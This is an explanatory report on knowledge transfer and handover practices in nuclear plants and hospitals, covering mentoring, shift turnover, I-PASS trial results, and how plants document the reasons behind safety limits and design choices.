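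Shadowing, in which the successor follows the expert and watches the work, is narrower. Fortune reported that Dave Stinson, an electrical engineer at the TVA's Sequoyah plant, spent several months working alongside Lamar Woodley, a veteran of 33 years, and by the age of 26 was responsible for keeping the plant's eight main transformers running. A few months may be enough to see most of the regular work, but if no serious fault occurs in that time, the successor never sees how the expert deals with one. A plant can fill part of this gap with simulator exercises, or by using the critical decision method to go through the expert's past incidents while the successor listens.

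Overlap in post goes further because the successor starts the job before the expert leaves, and can make decisions and mistakes while the expert is still there to correct them. The plant meanwhile pays two people for one position, which may explain why Kozloduy planned an overlap for only one of its five most urgent cases. For the other four, it planned to name a successor immediately.

A large mentoring program doesn't necessarily protect the knowledge most at risk. Rosatom piloted its mentoring system at 17 companies in 2013 and introduced it fully the next year. Mentoring was mandatory for new hires, newly appointed managers and employees with high potential. Mentoring to transfer core expertise was optional and meant for organizations that had identified a risk of losing it. The number of mentoring pairs at such a company would therefore mostly reflect its efforts to onboard new staff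 and prepare managers.

A drawback of all these arrangements, according to the IAEA, is that the knowledge passes directly from one person to another and nobody records it in a lasting form that others can use. If the successor resigns two years later, the plant has to start again, this time without the expert. Know-why is especially vulnerable. A successor who uses a temperature limit every day will remember the number but can easily forget or distort the reason for it, and nobody can check his version against the original. The IAEA therefore advises plants to consider adding a second method that leaves a record. The expert and successor could, for instance, write down the reason for each unusual limit as they come to it.

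The evidence for mentoring in the nuclear industry comes largely from experience. The 2022 guide draws on case studies from IAEA member states, which are useful for setting up a program. To measure how much knowledge mentoring transfers, a plant would have to test successors before and after mentoring and compare them with colleagues who had no mentor.

### Bringing back retirees

Some employers rehire retirees for short periods to train a successor or document what they know. In 2006, Fortune found that many large companies seemed to rely mainly on persuading older employees to stay on or return as consultants. This gives the employer more time, but if the retiree only does the old job again, the employer still depends on the same person for that knowledge.

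Retirees are most useful for answering questions that nobody thought to ask before they left, such as why an engineer set a limit that the plant now wants to change. A phone call may save weeks of searching through archives if the engineer is still alive, willing to help and able to remember.

### Why experts hold back

All of these methods depend on the expert's cooperation, and many experts are willing. The IAEA reports that some feel honoured to be recognized as experts, and that some believe they owe it to younger colleagues because of what they gained during their own careers. Others regard their knowledge as personal property, or fear losing their status or their job once someone else has it. This fear has some basis, since a retention plan often names the person who will take over. Atomenergomash, the Rosatom division that makes power plant equipment, found that its experts had little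 motivation to prepare their own replacements.

Employers can encourage employees to share information by promising how they will use it. Only about 40 percent of employees answered the TVA's first questionnaire on retirement plans, but the rate doubled the following year, after a campaign to convince them that their answers weren't binding. Employees give up less by naming a retirement date than by sharing the knowledge that makes them indispensable, so a promise alone may be less effective at getting experts to share what they know in an interview or with a successor they mentor.

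A reward won't persuade experts to share special knowledge if they don't think they have any. Asking them about real incidents is more likely to help, because they only have to describe what happened, and the interviewer can pick out what a newcomer would not have noticed.

Employers have offered experts many kinds of reward for passing on their knowledge. ČEZ gives them extra training and language lessons, trips to international conferences, health and fitness benefits, and money for exceptional contributions. It also runs an annual contest for the best experience report, and a top manager presents experts with a certificate. Atomenergomash offered career advancement, pay linked to performance indicators and a special pension program. The pension suits people near retirement, who have little use for a promotion. Kozloduy considered its staff willing enough to teach younger colleagues without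 extra incentives.

ČEZ reports that its mix of rewards encouraged employees to share knowledge, but the IAEA's account of the program gives no figures. It is unclear whether the money made a difference or recognition alone would have been enough.

An expert who is willing to teach isn't necessarily good at it. Atomenergomash asked potential experts about their teaching skills and health as well as their motivation, and it also assessed possible successors. Across six companies, it identified nearly 160 people with unique and critical knowledge and another 87 with knowledge worth passing on, and selected more than 100 successors. Unless there were far more than 100 successors, some must have been assigned more than one expert, or some experts had no successor.

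### The last few weeks

An exit interview takes place after an employee announces they are leaving. In the IAEA's description, the employee, their manager and their successor meet as often as possible and take notes. This works well for unfinished tasks, contacts and file locations, because the employee can list them and the successor can use them immediately.

A handover in the expert's last few weeks works badly for passing on expertise. The time is too short to train a successor, and the successor doesn't yet know enough to notice what the expert leaves out. Successors think of their best questions after they have tried the job and got stuck, by which time the expert has gone. An early interview lets the successor work from the notes for a while and come back with questions while the expert is still there.

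Managers sometimes learn only in an exit interview that the person leaving has rare knowledge. The IAEA's mentoring guide advises them to pair the expert with a less experienced colleague before the departure date and, if necessary, to add interviews, knowledge maps or video. This is sound advice for an emergency, but managers should also ask why their audit missed the knowledge.

### Recording why a rule arose

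Interviews and mentoring pairs serve a particular successor. An organization can also write for people who will join decades later and never meet anyone who took part in the original decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, does this in its NUREG/KM series (KM stands for "knowledge management"). The NRC listed 19 titles in the series in August 2025.

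Several reports in the series are histories of the ideas behind the rules. One traces how the NRC developed its safety goals, and another reviews its decisions on severe accidents. A third covers defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection in case one fails, and a fourth covers WASH-1400, the study that introduced risk assessment to reactor regulation. The series also includes digests on events that shaped the NRC's thinking, such as the 1975 fire at the TVA's Browns Ferry plant and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Someone who thinks a fire protection rule is excessive can read about the Browns Ferry fire before proposing to relax the rule.

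One volume sets out the technical and regulatory bases for Regulatory Guide 1.236, which covers accidents in which a control rod suddenly drops or is ejected from the reactor core. It comes closer than any other volume to recording why a particular requirement exists. Other volumes have little to do with the origin of rules. One, for example, preserves the data behind tables used to calculate how much heat fuel can safely give off.

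Such histories avoid the main weakness of mentoring, since any number of people can read them and check them against other documents. But they mostly cover national policies and major events. An engineer who wants to know why a plant set a pressure limit at a particular value will need that plant's design records.

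## What does a structured handover contain, and does it prevent errors?

A control room crew hands over the plant at every change of shift, while an engineer hands over a career's work only once. The incoming crew mostly needs to know the plant's current state, and plants have made this exchange a fixed procedure, often called a shift turnover. Hospitals have done the same for patient handovers, and researchers there have measured whether the procedure prevents errors.

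### How a control room changes shift

The steps below come mainly from the *Guide to Good Practices for Operations Turnover* (1993), which the U.S. Department of Energy wrote for the contractors who run its facilities. The department has since archived the guide, but nuclear power plants use much the same procedure.

1. The outgoing operator prepares throughout the shift, writing events in a log, instrument readings on round sheets and equipment status on a board. Just before the relief arrives, the operator brings a turnover checklist up to date.
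2. The incoming operator reads the checklist and then the logs, going back to the last shift they worked. Someone returning from holiday has more to read.
3. The two walk along the control panels together, looking at switch positions, lit alarms and chart recorders. The incoming operator asks about anything unfamiliar.
4. They discuss unusual events, planned maintenance and anything the checklist left out. For important messages, the listener repeats what they heard and the speaker confirms or corrects it.
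5. The outgoing operator judges whether the relief is alert and understands the condition of the plant. If so, the incoming operator accepts responsibility and signs for it in the log. If not, the outgoing operator stays in charge and calls a supervisor.

A supervisor also briefs the whole crew on the plant's status and the work ahead. The handover should take place only when conditions are stable and not, for instance, while operators are starting a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor. Managers limit access to the control area during the handover because the crew still has to run the plant.

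The department advises managers to choose checklist items by considering what could go wrong if someone forgot to pass them on. Typical items include out-of-service safety equipment, running time limits, temporary changes to procedures, and disabled alarms. The checklist directs the operator to the logs but doesn't replace them.

The incoming operator's signature makes clear who is in charge. It also gives them a good reason to keep asking questions before they sign, because afterward they are responsible for any problem they overlooked.

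### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed it and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

During the day, contractors had removed a safety valve from the pipework of one of two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that forms from natural gas. They couldn't refit it before the end of the shift, so they covered the opening with a metal plate called a blind flange. That evening the other pump stopped. The night crew knew that the first pump's planned overhaul had not begun, so they tried to restart it, unaware that the valve was missing. Cullen concluded that condensate had most probably leaked at the flange and exploded.

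The Department of Energy's guide, published five years later, lists temporary changes that a turnover checklist may need to include, such as blank flanges and disabled safety valves. The night crew did not know about the blank flange or the disabled valve. A checklist would have helped only if the person filling it in had known about the valve. The contractors worked under a separate permit from the one for the pump's overhaul, so it was easy to treat the two jobs as unrelated.

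Cullen found that the failure to pass on information at shift handover was one of many factors in the disaster. Better communication might have prevented the first explosion, but other failures made the fire much worse. For example, the crew had switched the firefighting water pumps to manual control, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas through connected pipelines after the fire started.

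*Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides an effective handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take over. HSE says the two sides should meet face to face, communicate in both speech and writing, share responsibility for the result, and take as much time as they need. It also advises employers to work out what the incoming staff need to know, rather than leave the outgoing staff to guess.

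According to HSE, most accidents that followed a communication failure at handover involved planned maintenance. In 1983, such a failure at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, led to the accidental discharge of highly radioactive liquid into the sea. HSE therefore recommends finishing maintenance within one shift where possible. On Piper Alpha, doing so would have removed the need to tell the next shift about a missing valve.

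Not all companies adopted these practices. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* summarizes an HSE study of shift handovers at 16 offshore companies. Some had not clearly defined who was responsible for what, others gave too little training or written guidance, and some did little or nothing to check how staff conducted handovers.

Industrial evidence comes mostly from accident investigations, which can show that a handover failed but not how often a better one would have prevented harm. Human Factors 101, a website on human performance at work, reports that several studies found more accidents around shift changes, especially at the start of a shift. Missing information could explain this, but so could the time a crew needs to settle in. *Shift Handover After Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013), a review of the field written after a 2005 explosion at a British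 fuel depot, found little new original research on handover.

### The five parts of I-PASS

Medicine has better evidence because hospitals hand over many patients every day and record what happens to them. The best-known format is I-PASS, which paediatricians developed for residents (doctors in specialist training), who take over each other's patients at the end of a shift. Its name is a mnemonic for its five parts. The last column applies them to an invented patient, a six-year-old with asthma.

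| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | She is improving but could get worse tonight. |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened and the current plan | She came in this morning with an asthma attack and uses an inhaler every three hours. |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Examine her at 8 p.m. and midnight. |
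| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | If her oxygen level falls below 92 percent, give oxygen and call the senior doctor. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | "I'll see her at eight and midnight, and call if she drops below 92." |

The format resembles a control room turnover. The action list corresponds to planned work, and the synthesis is a read-back. Unlike an equipment status list, the contingency plan prepares the incoming doctor for events that might happen.

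### What happened at nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS at nine paediatric training programs in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and measured errors again for six months at the same time of year as before. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-playing, and could use a computer module. Senior doctors observed their handovers and gave feedback.

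At each hospital, a research nurse searched medical records, incident reports and surveys of residents for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm (adverse events) per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
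| Non-preventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 | Not significant |

Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. But the study had no control group, and other safety efforts during the same period could also have reduced preventable errors without affecting non-preventable harm.

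The results also varied by hospital. Handovers improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six, and at two of the others the error rate rose slightly. At the hospital with the largest fall, errors dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would have been about 17 percent, though this figure understates the effect because it leaves out the best result.

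Nearly half the errors before the change involved medication, and the rate of these errors did not fall significantly, perhaps because a well-informed doctor can still write down the wrong dose. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which makes sense if incoming doctors understood each patient better.

### Later results, including trials that found no effect

A larger project followed at 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals, and covered both adult and paediatric wards. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, report that the share of handovers in which doctors usually or always included all five parts rose from 20 to 66 percent for spoken handovers and from 10 to 74 percent for written ones. Residents also reported 47 percent fewer harmful events from poor handovers, with major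 events falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year and minor events from 17.5 to 9.3.

These figures on harm are weaker evidence than those from the nine hospitals. They come from residents' own reports, without independent review of medical records, and people who have just learned a new method may expect fewer problems and notice fewer. The organizers chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for their strong teams and institutional support, and the study again had no control group. Six of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, but they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

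The format took considerable effort to introduce. Outside mentors coached each hospital for about 18 months, and an average of 25 senior doctors per hospital helped observe handovers and give feedback. The extra work therefore seems to lie in training and supervision, since the handover conversation itself takes hardly any longer.

Better handovers do not always lead to measurably less harm. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handovers. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of the nine targeted elements were still better than before, but there was no significant difference in readmissions or complications such as urinary tract infections. Many of these complications are rare and have causes unrelated to handover, so a study like this could easily miss a modest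 benefit.

A stricter test was a randomized trial in six paediatric intensive care units in Argentina. The units switched to a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times, in random order, so that those that had switched could be compared with those that had not. Staff followed the format much more closely after the switch, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates was 0.74 to 1.34. The largest reduction in that range is 26 percent, slightly less than the 30 percent reduction at the nine North American hospitals.

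The HandiCAP trial is often mentioned in the same debate, but it tested whether patients do worse when one anaesthetist hands over to another during an operation. Earlier studies suggested that they do. The meta-analysis *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* combined 13 retrospective studies with one randomized trial and found a 44 percent higher relative risk of death or serious complications in hospital after a handover. But long and difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift, so the patients with handovers may have been at greater risk anyway. The review also urges caution.

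Random assignment avoids this problem. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality, readmission, or postoperative complications among adults*, assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients in Germany to have either a complete handover or none during major surgery. Within 30 days, 268 of 891 patients with a handover (30.1 percent) had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 284 of 881 without one (32.2 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more. A 44 percent increase in risk would have meant about 14 points more, which is well outside that interval.

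HandiCAP is reassuring about daytime handovers in well-staffed hospitals, but it did not compare structured and unstructured handovers. ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, notes that the trial ran at 12 centres, which had no standard handover protocol. Melanie Meersch-Dini, who led the trial, said in a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials that the researchers told staff what information to pass on but not how. The trial also excluded nights and weekends, when tired staff may be more likely to forget something.

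The evidence is therefore strong that training improves what people include in a handover, and weaker that this reduces harm.

### Shift, project and post

Staff at plants and hospitals also hand over projects and job roles. These handovers differ from shift handovers in what the successor needs to know and how soon someone notices missing information.

| Handover | What changes hands | What the successor most needs | When a gap tends to appear |
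|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | The running of a plant or the care of patients for the next several hours | The current state and the next actions | Within hours |
| Project | An unfinished piece of work | Open tasks, promises and earlier decisions | After weeks or months, often at a deadline |
| Post | A lasting responsibility, sometimes with the power to change rules | Skills, contacts and the reasons for existing rules | Perhaps years later, when someone proposes a change |

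The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Transition Process for Decommissioning Power Reactors* (2019) gives a good example of a failed project handover. When a US reactor closes permanently, NRC project managers oversee the transition from operation to dismantling. The auditors examined six sites that had begun this transition since 2012 and counted at least 29 project managers, or nearly five per site. The NRC had no formal process for passing knowledge from one manager to the next.

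One plant's owner told the auditors that in October 2018 the NRC had promised to consult another federal agency about a requirement the owner considered obsolete, and to finish by June 2019. When the owner asked about progress in March 2019, the project manager had left the NRC and the successor had never heard of the matter. The work fell six months behind. The auditors judged the overall transfer of oversight effective but inefficient, and recommended a formal process for passing on project managers' knowledge.

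A list of outstanding promises would probably have prevented this delay. A job is harder to hand over than a list. The new holder needs skills that take years of mentoring or overlap with a predecessor to acquire, and may also need to decide whether a rule still makes sense. Someone who takes over an AI developer's safety framework would need to make the same judgment.

Neither I-PASS nor the control room procedure is designed for that decision. In the asthma example, the incoming doctor learns to call for help if the girl's oxygen level falls below 92 percent. None of the five parts requires anyone to explain why the hospital chose 92. The incoming doctor doesn't need the reason to care for the girl for one night, but a doctor revising the hospital's asthma guidelines would.

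The U.S. Department of Energy advises keeping the turnover "strictly focused on the work station status and operation". It wants operators to discuss why any alarms are on, but those reasons concern the current state, such as a pump that has stopped for maintenance, rather than why the designers set the alarm at a particular pressure. This focus is sensible because discussing design history could distract a crew from recent changes, such as a valve that somebody removed that afternoon.

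The hospital studies provide no evidence that successors learn the reasons behind the rules they inherit. The studies counted errors and harm among patients, usually within days or weeks of a handover. A hospital could do well on these measures even if nobody there remembered why a rule existed. To test whether a handover preserves these reasons, researchers would have to ask successors to explain the rules, or show them a proposed change and see whether they recognize what it would put at risk.

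## How do nuclear plants record the reasons behind their safety limits?

A nuclear plant records its safety limits and the reasons for them in three layers of documents. The top layer contains the limits that operators follow. The middle layer is the design basis, which sets out what the safety equipment must do and on what assumptions. The bottom layer contains the calculations and tests showing that the equipment can do it. An engineer who wants to change a limit needs all three layers.

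A draft guide from the NRC (2000) used the auxiliary feedwater system as an example to show where the design basis ends and supporting information begins. This system pumps water into the steam generators if the normal supply fails, so that they can keep removing heat from the reactor.

| Layer | Example from auxiliary feedwater | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | How many pumps must be ready for use, and how long the plant may run with one out of service | Technical specifications, which form part of the operating licence |
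| Design basis | The total flow the system must deliver, and the steam generator pressure it must deliver it against | Safety analysis report, which the operator submits to the NRC and updates |
| Supporting information | The flow from each pump, the highest pressure the pipes are designed for, and the calculations behind both | Safety analysis report and the design files of the operator and its suppliers |

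Engineers and regulators argued for years about the boundary between the lower two layers. US regulations define the design basis as functions and controlling values. Imbro (1991), in *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs*, reports that some utilities therefore concluded that they needed only these, not the supporting analyses. Staff at a plant without the analyses would know how much water the pumps must deliver but could not show why that amount is enough. The draft guide acknowledges that the NRC's own staff had also applied the definition inconsistently.

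### The Bases in a US plant's technical specifications

Section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*) requires anyone applying to operate a reactor to propose technical specifications and submit a summary of the "bases or reasons" for them. Engineers call this summary the Bases. It accompanies the application but by law "shall not become part of the technical specifications". The rule dates from December 1968, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, described the same arrangement in a guide for applicants (AEC, 1974).

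Unlike the limits themselves, the reasons recorded in the Bases are therefore not binding. An operator needs the NRC's approval to change a limit, but under the NRC's standard specifications it can usually revise the Bases itself, after checking that the revision doesn't amount to a change that needs approval. This makes it easy to correct or expand an explanation. But an operator could also gradually rewrite a reason to suit current practice, so a careful operator would keep the earlier versions.

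The rule does not require reasons for administrative controls, such as those for organization, procedures, record keeping and internal review. A plant may therefore have a written reason for every pressure limit but none for requiring a particular committee to review changes. Many provisions in an AI developer's safety framework are also administrative.

For other requirements, an NRC policy statement from 1993 explains what the Bases should cover. By then the specifications had become unwieldy. Without clear criteria for what belonged in them, they had grown since 1969 to include nearly every NRC requirement on running a reactor. The resulting flood of requests to amend licences was taking attention away from more important matters. The NRC decided to move the less important requirements elsewhere and to improve the explanations for the rest. For each remaining specification, the Bases should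 explain:

- which criterion requires it to be in the technical specifications at all;
- why the required equipment or performance is the least that safe operation needs, and why the requirement applies in the plant conditions it does;
- why operators must take a particular action if they can't meet the requirement, and what justifies running the plant in a reduced state for the time allowed;
- why any safety limit is set where it is;
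- what each routine test verifies, and why operators must do it that often.

The policy also calls for a clear basis for each number, condition and definition. Someone revising a rule later is likely to need the reasons for its exceptions in particular. For example, if a plant may run for three days with one pump out of service, they need to know whether three days reflects the risk of an accident in that time, the usual length of a repair, or both.

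Marvin Lewis of Philadelphia wrote to the NRC that moving limits out of the licence would let operators change them without applying for an amendment, and that the public would lose its opportunity to intervene. Grimes (1994), an NRC division director, replied that established processes, including criteria for when a change needs the NRC's approval, would still control these limits. His reply addressed safety better than public participation, because an operator can make many such changes without a public proceeding. The relocated limits also fall outside the legal requirement for a statement of reasons.

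In 1995 the NRC added to its regulations the criteria for what must stay in the technical specifications (Federal Register, 1995). It also publishes model specifications with Bases for each reactor type, and continually updates them with approved generic changes called "travelers" (NRC, *Technical Specifications*). The fifth revision of the set for Babcock and Wilcox reactors draws on experience at plants that had used earlier versions (NRC, 2021). A shared text saves each plant from reconstructing the same explanation, and engineers at one plant can correct an error for all of them. But it can't include the reasons for values specific to one plant, so the operator has to add those.

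### A pressure limit and its published basis

One of the simplest examples is in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005). The pressure in the reactor coolant system must not exceed 2,735 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, or about 189 bar. The Bases explain the number in four steps:

1. If the metal cladding around the fuel fails, radioactive material enters the coolant. The vessel and pipes that hold the coolant then become the main barrier against a release.
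2. The system's design pressure is 2,500 pounds per square inch, measured from a vacuum.
3. During a disturbance, the engineering code for the vessel allows 110 percent of the design pressure. The code for the pipes, valves and fittings allows 120 percent.
4. The lower allowance applies. That gives 2,750 pounds measured from a vacuum, or about 2,735 above atmospheric pressure.

This explanation helps engineers judge proposed changes to the limit. If a plant replaces some pipes with stronger ones, for example, someone may propose raising it. An engineer who knew only the number could not tell whether the stronger pipes justified the change, but the Bases show that they don't, because the limit comes from the vessel.

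The explanation in the Bases doesn't cover why the code allows 110 percent for the vessel, or why the designers chose a design pressure of 2,500. An engineer would have to look for those reasons in the history of the code and the designers' files. The Bases summarize and rely on other documents, so the NRC wants them to cite the relevant licensing documents. Some plants could no longer find their calculations, and without them an engineer can't trace a limit back to its original reasons.

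A full rationale record would also state what would justify changing the limit, such as a new vessel with a higher design pressure. Readers of the Bases have to work that out themselves, which is easy for a limit that follows from simple arithmetic but much harder for one that rests on judgment.

### Design-bases documents

The Bases explain the limits in the licence, but a plant also contains thousands of design choices that the specifications don't cover. In the 1980s, utilities began to collect the reasons for these choices in design-bases documents. Most of these documents cover one system, such as auxiliary feedwater, but some cover a topic that affects the whole plant, like earthquakes or fire. They summarize the design intent and cite the drawings and calculations.

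Imbro led an NRC team that surveyed these documents in 1989 at six utilities and one reactor vendor, spending two to three days at each. The contents varied:

| In most of the documents | In only some of them |
|---|---|
| Regulatory requirements and promises to the NRC, with exceptions | How the design meets those requirements |
| What the system and its components do | Why the designers chose each design value |
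| What the system needs from other systems, such as power or cooling water | What margin remains between actual performance and the design value |
| Requirements for instruments, controls and tests | The reasons for set points and alarms |
| References to drawings, calculations and letters | Past modifications and why the plant made them |

The left column mostly lists what the system has to do, while the right column contains most of the reasons for the design. In an appendix, Imbro recommends these extra items to other utilities and notes that most of them had appeared at only one utility. Even companies spending heavily on recording their design basis often left out the reasons for individual choices.

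A history of modifications keeps later engineers from undoing a repair. For example, if a plant raised an alarm setting after a series of false alarms, an engineer who doesn't know the reason may see an unusually high value and lower it again. The vendor's experience suggests that such histories are hard to write afterward, because records of past design changes didn't always state the reason.

Sometimes the reason lies outside the plant. Imbro gives the example of a tank that collects the steam released when a reactor's pressure relief valves open. Engineers may have calculated its volume for one plant, then enlarged it for the next in proportion to the reactor's power. The second plant has no original calculation of its own, so its records need to identify the first plant and explain the scaling. Otherwise a later engineer may spend weeks searching for the missing calculation.

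One utility estimated that each document required 1,500 staff hours and about $300,000, including plant checks and replacing missing calculations. Each program was to include between 18 and 84 documents. At $300,000 each, a program would have cost between $5.4 million and $25 million in the prices of the time. Imbro concludes that the expense is justified on economic grounds alone, because engineers can prepare changes and answer safety questions faster. But the survey contains no measured savings, and Imbro concedes that the gain in safety is hard to measure in the short term.

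At one utility, contractors wrote high-quality documents, but the design engineers had taken no part in writing them, didn't know what they contained and apparently didn't consult them. Another utility stopped after a pilot because the contractor's drafts seemed to be little more than embellished descriptions of the system. Imbro therefore advises utilities to have their own engineers write the documents, which also teaches those engineers the reasons for the design. The advice is plausible, but the survey did not compare how often engineers at different utilities used the documents.

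Accuracy was another weakness. Most of the utilities checked that their staff had copied information correctly from older sources, but few checked the sources themselves. They generally accepted existing calculations without examining the assumptions, which can give false confidence in the recorded reasons. One utility did better by comparing assumptions with real events, such as the plant's response when lightning cut off its outside power supply.

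### Recording reasons that no regulation required

Imbro argues that the documents should contain "all the rationale used in arriving at the final design", including reasons unrelated to regulation, because safety requirements don't determine every part of a safety system. For example, the designers of the heat exchanger that cools a reactor after shutdown may have wanted it to bring the reactor to refuelling temperature within, say, 24 hours, since a plant earns nothing while it waits. If meeting that target takes a bigger exchanger than safety requires, the target determines the size.

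An engineer who has only the safety requirement will then see a lot of spare capacity. He might reasonably use some of it for another purpose, then discover at the next refuelling that the plant now takes two days to cool down. Imbro also warns that if the limiting consideration was an unregulated one, someone who unknowingly violates its assumptions could leave the system unable to work in an emergency.

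Utilities objected that a more complete record might produce more discrepancies to report, since they must tell the NRC when a plant is outside its design basis. Some also believed that outsiders treated a large number of reports as a sign of poor management. Imbro replies that a discrepancy is reportable only if it concerns the design basis as the regulations define it, so involving something in a design-bases document isn't enough. Leaving out the commercial reasons would make the documents less useful without any legal benefit.

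That reply was probably less reassuring in 1991 than it seems now, because nine years later the NRC was still working out what the regulatory definition covered. A company that isn't sure which written reasons could create a legal duty has an incentive to write down fewer.

Records of individual decisions can also hide their combined effect. A plant starts with spare capacity in many systems, and each small modification uses up a little. Imbro describes engineers who kept adding equipment to electrical systems, each confident that there was ample margin, until the emergency diesel generators would have had to run above their continuous rating. None of the six utilities kept thorough track of the remaining margin.

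Engineers sometimes filed the justification for a small change with the paperwork for that modification instead of with the calculation it affected. The next engineer then had to retrieve every earlier modification to find out how much margin was left. Imbro recommends listing all the calculations for a system in one place, so that an engineer can see whether the original analysis is still valid. The list needs a maintainer with the authority to insist that others contribute to it.

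### The design authority

The IAEA's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), by the advisory group INSAG, assigns responsibility for keeping design knowledge to a design authority, a named body inside the operating organization that also approves design changes. To do this, the design authority has to understand why the design is as it is and have access to the research and analysis behind it. A named body is important because the people who built the plant work for many companies, and each knows only part of it.

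The design authority can rely on what INSAG calls responsible designers, such as the company that supplied the reactor, for specialist knowledge of particular parts, so it doesn't need to hold every detail itself. A formal agreement should state what each designer must maintain and provide. But the operator remains responsible for safety, so the design authority must know enough to judge the designers' advice.

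Imbro's survey shows how easily these links can break. Reactor vendors generally gave utilities the assumptions and results of their main accident analyses, but kept the methods and computer codes to themselves. One vendor kept a private library of calculations in an office near a utility's headquarters. A utility that bought fuel from a different supplier typically moved the analyses to that supplier too. When a utility returned to its original vendor for a modification, the work usually went to a contracting group that had not designed the reactor. A utility may therefore hire the right company without reaching the people who know the reasons.

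Staffing is hardest for small operators. The six utilities had between 20 and 135 corporate engineers per reactor. Some could prepare major modifications themselves, while others mainly managed contractors and could not, for example, analyse the stresses in their own pipes. A company with one reactor needs many of the same specialities as a company with ten, but has far less work to keep each specialist busy and in practice.

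A new operator that buys a finished plant has engineers who took no part in the design decisions and may not know what to ask the vendor. It can send staff to work with the designers before the designers move on.

Imbro considers it difficult but not necessarily unacceptable for a utility to rely heavily on contractors. The utility's own staff must be able to ask the right questions, and the survey team found that sometimes they could not. Imbro suggests that a utility can keep a competent staff by doing 40 to 50 percent of its modifications itself, including complex ones. This seems a sensible way to keep design knowledge in use, but the team based the figure on judgment rather than on a comparison of results.

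Even a plant with a large staff may have no one responsible for knowing the reason behind a particular design choice. The plants had systems engineers, who each looked after the physical condition of certain equipment and knew how it worked, but not always the trade-offs behind its design. In the design departments, any of several people might modify the same system, so probably none of them fully understood its history. Imbro recommends assigning each system, along with its design-bases document, to one design engineer. When that engineer leaves the role, it is then clear which reasons must be handed over and to whom.

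### Checking a proposed change against recorded reasons

In 1986, inspectors at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant found that the utility had left out some check valves, which allow flow in only one direction. The NRC had approved the design on condition that it include them. Without the valves, a broken steam line and a single electrical failure could together have emptied both steam generators and cut off their emergency water supply. The utility had removed the valves from the design because of concerns about operating them, without considering what they were meant to prevent.

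Section 50.59 of the federal regulations is meant to catch such cases. It lets an operator change the plant or its procedures without the NRC's approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications or fail any of eight tests. Staff usually begin with a short screening to check whether the change could adversely affect a function, procedure or method in the safety analysis report. If it could, they do a full evaluation. The table groups the eight tests and lists what someone has to know to apply them.

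| Would the change ... | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|
| make an accident, or a malfunction of important equipment, more than minimally more likely? | How likely the existing analysis assumes them to be, and why |
| make the consequences of either more than minimally worse? | The releases and radiation doses already calculated |
| make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result? | Which accidents and failures the designers considered |
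| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | The limit and the barrier it protects |
| replace a method of analysis described in the safety analysis report? | How the original analysts reached their result |

A "yes" means the operator must apply for a licence amendment before making the change. The NRC adopted the present tests in 1999. Before that, the main test was whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question", a phrase that left more room for disagreement.

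The tests require engineers to use the recorded reasons. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a reviewer who asked what new accident might result from removing the valves would have had to find out what the valves did. The reviewer must also write down why the change needs no approval, which adds to the plant's records. A good modification file needs both this reason for believing the change is safe and the reason someone wanted it, which the reviewer's explanation may not include.

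But the tests refer mainly to the safety analysis report, which Imbro describes as a licensing document that lacks much of what a designer needs and can be up to 18 months out of date. A change could pass all eight tests and still defeat a purpose missing from the report, such as cooling the reactor quickly enough for refuelling, so a reviewer should also consult the design-bases document.

### Keeping track of promises to the regulator

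Operators also make commitments to the NRC. After an equipment failure, for example, an operator may promise in a letter to inspect certain valves every month. Such a promise can affect maintenance for decades, and the reason for it may appear only in that letter.

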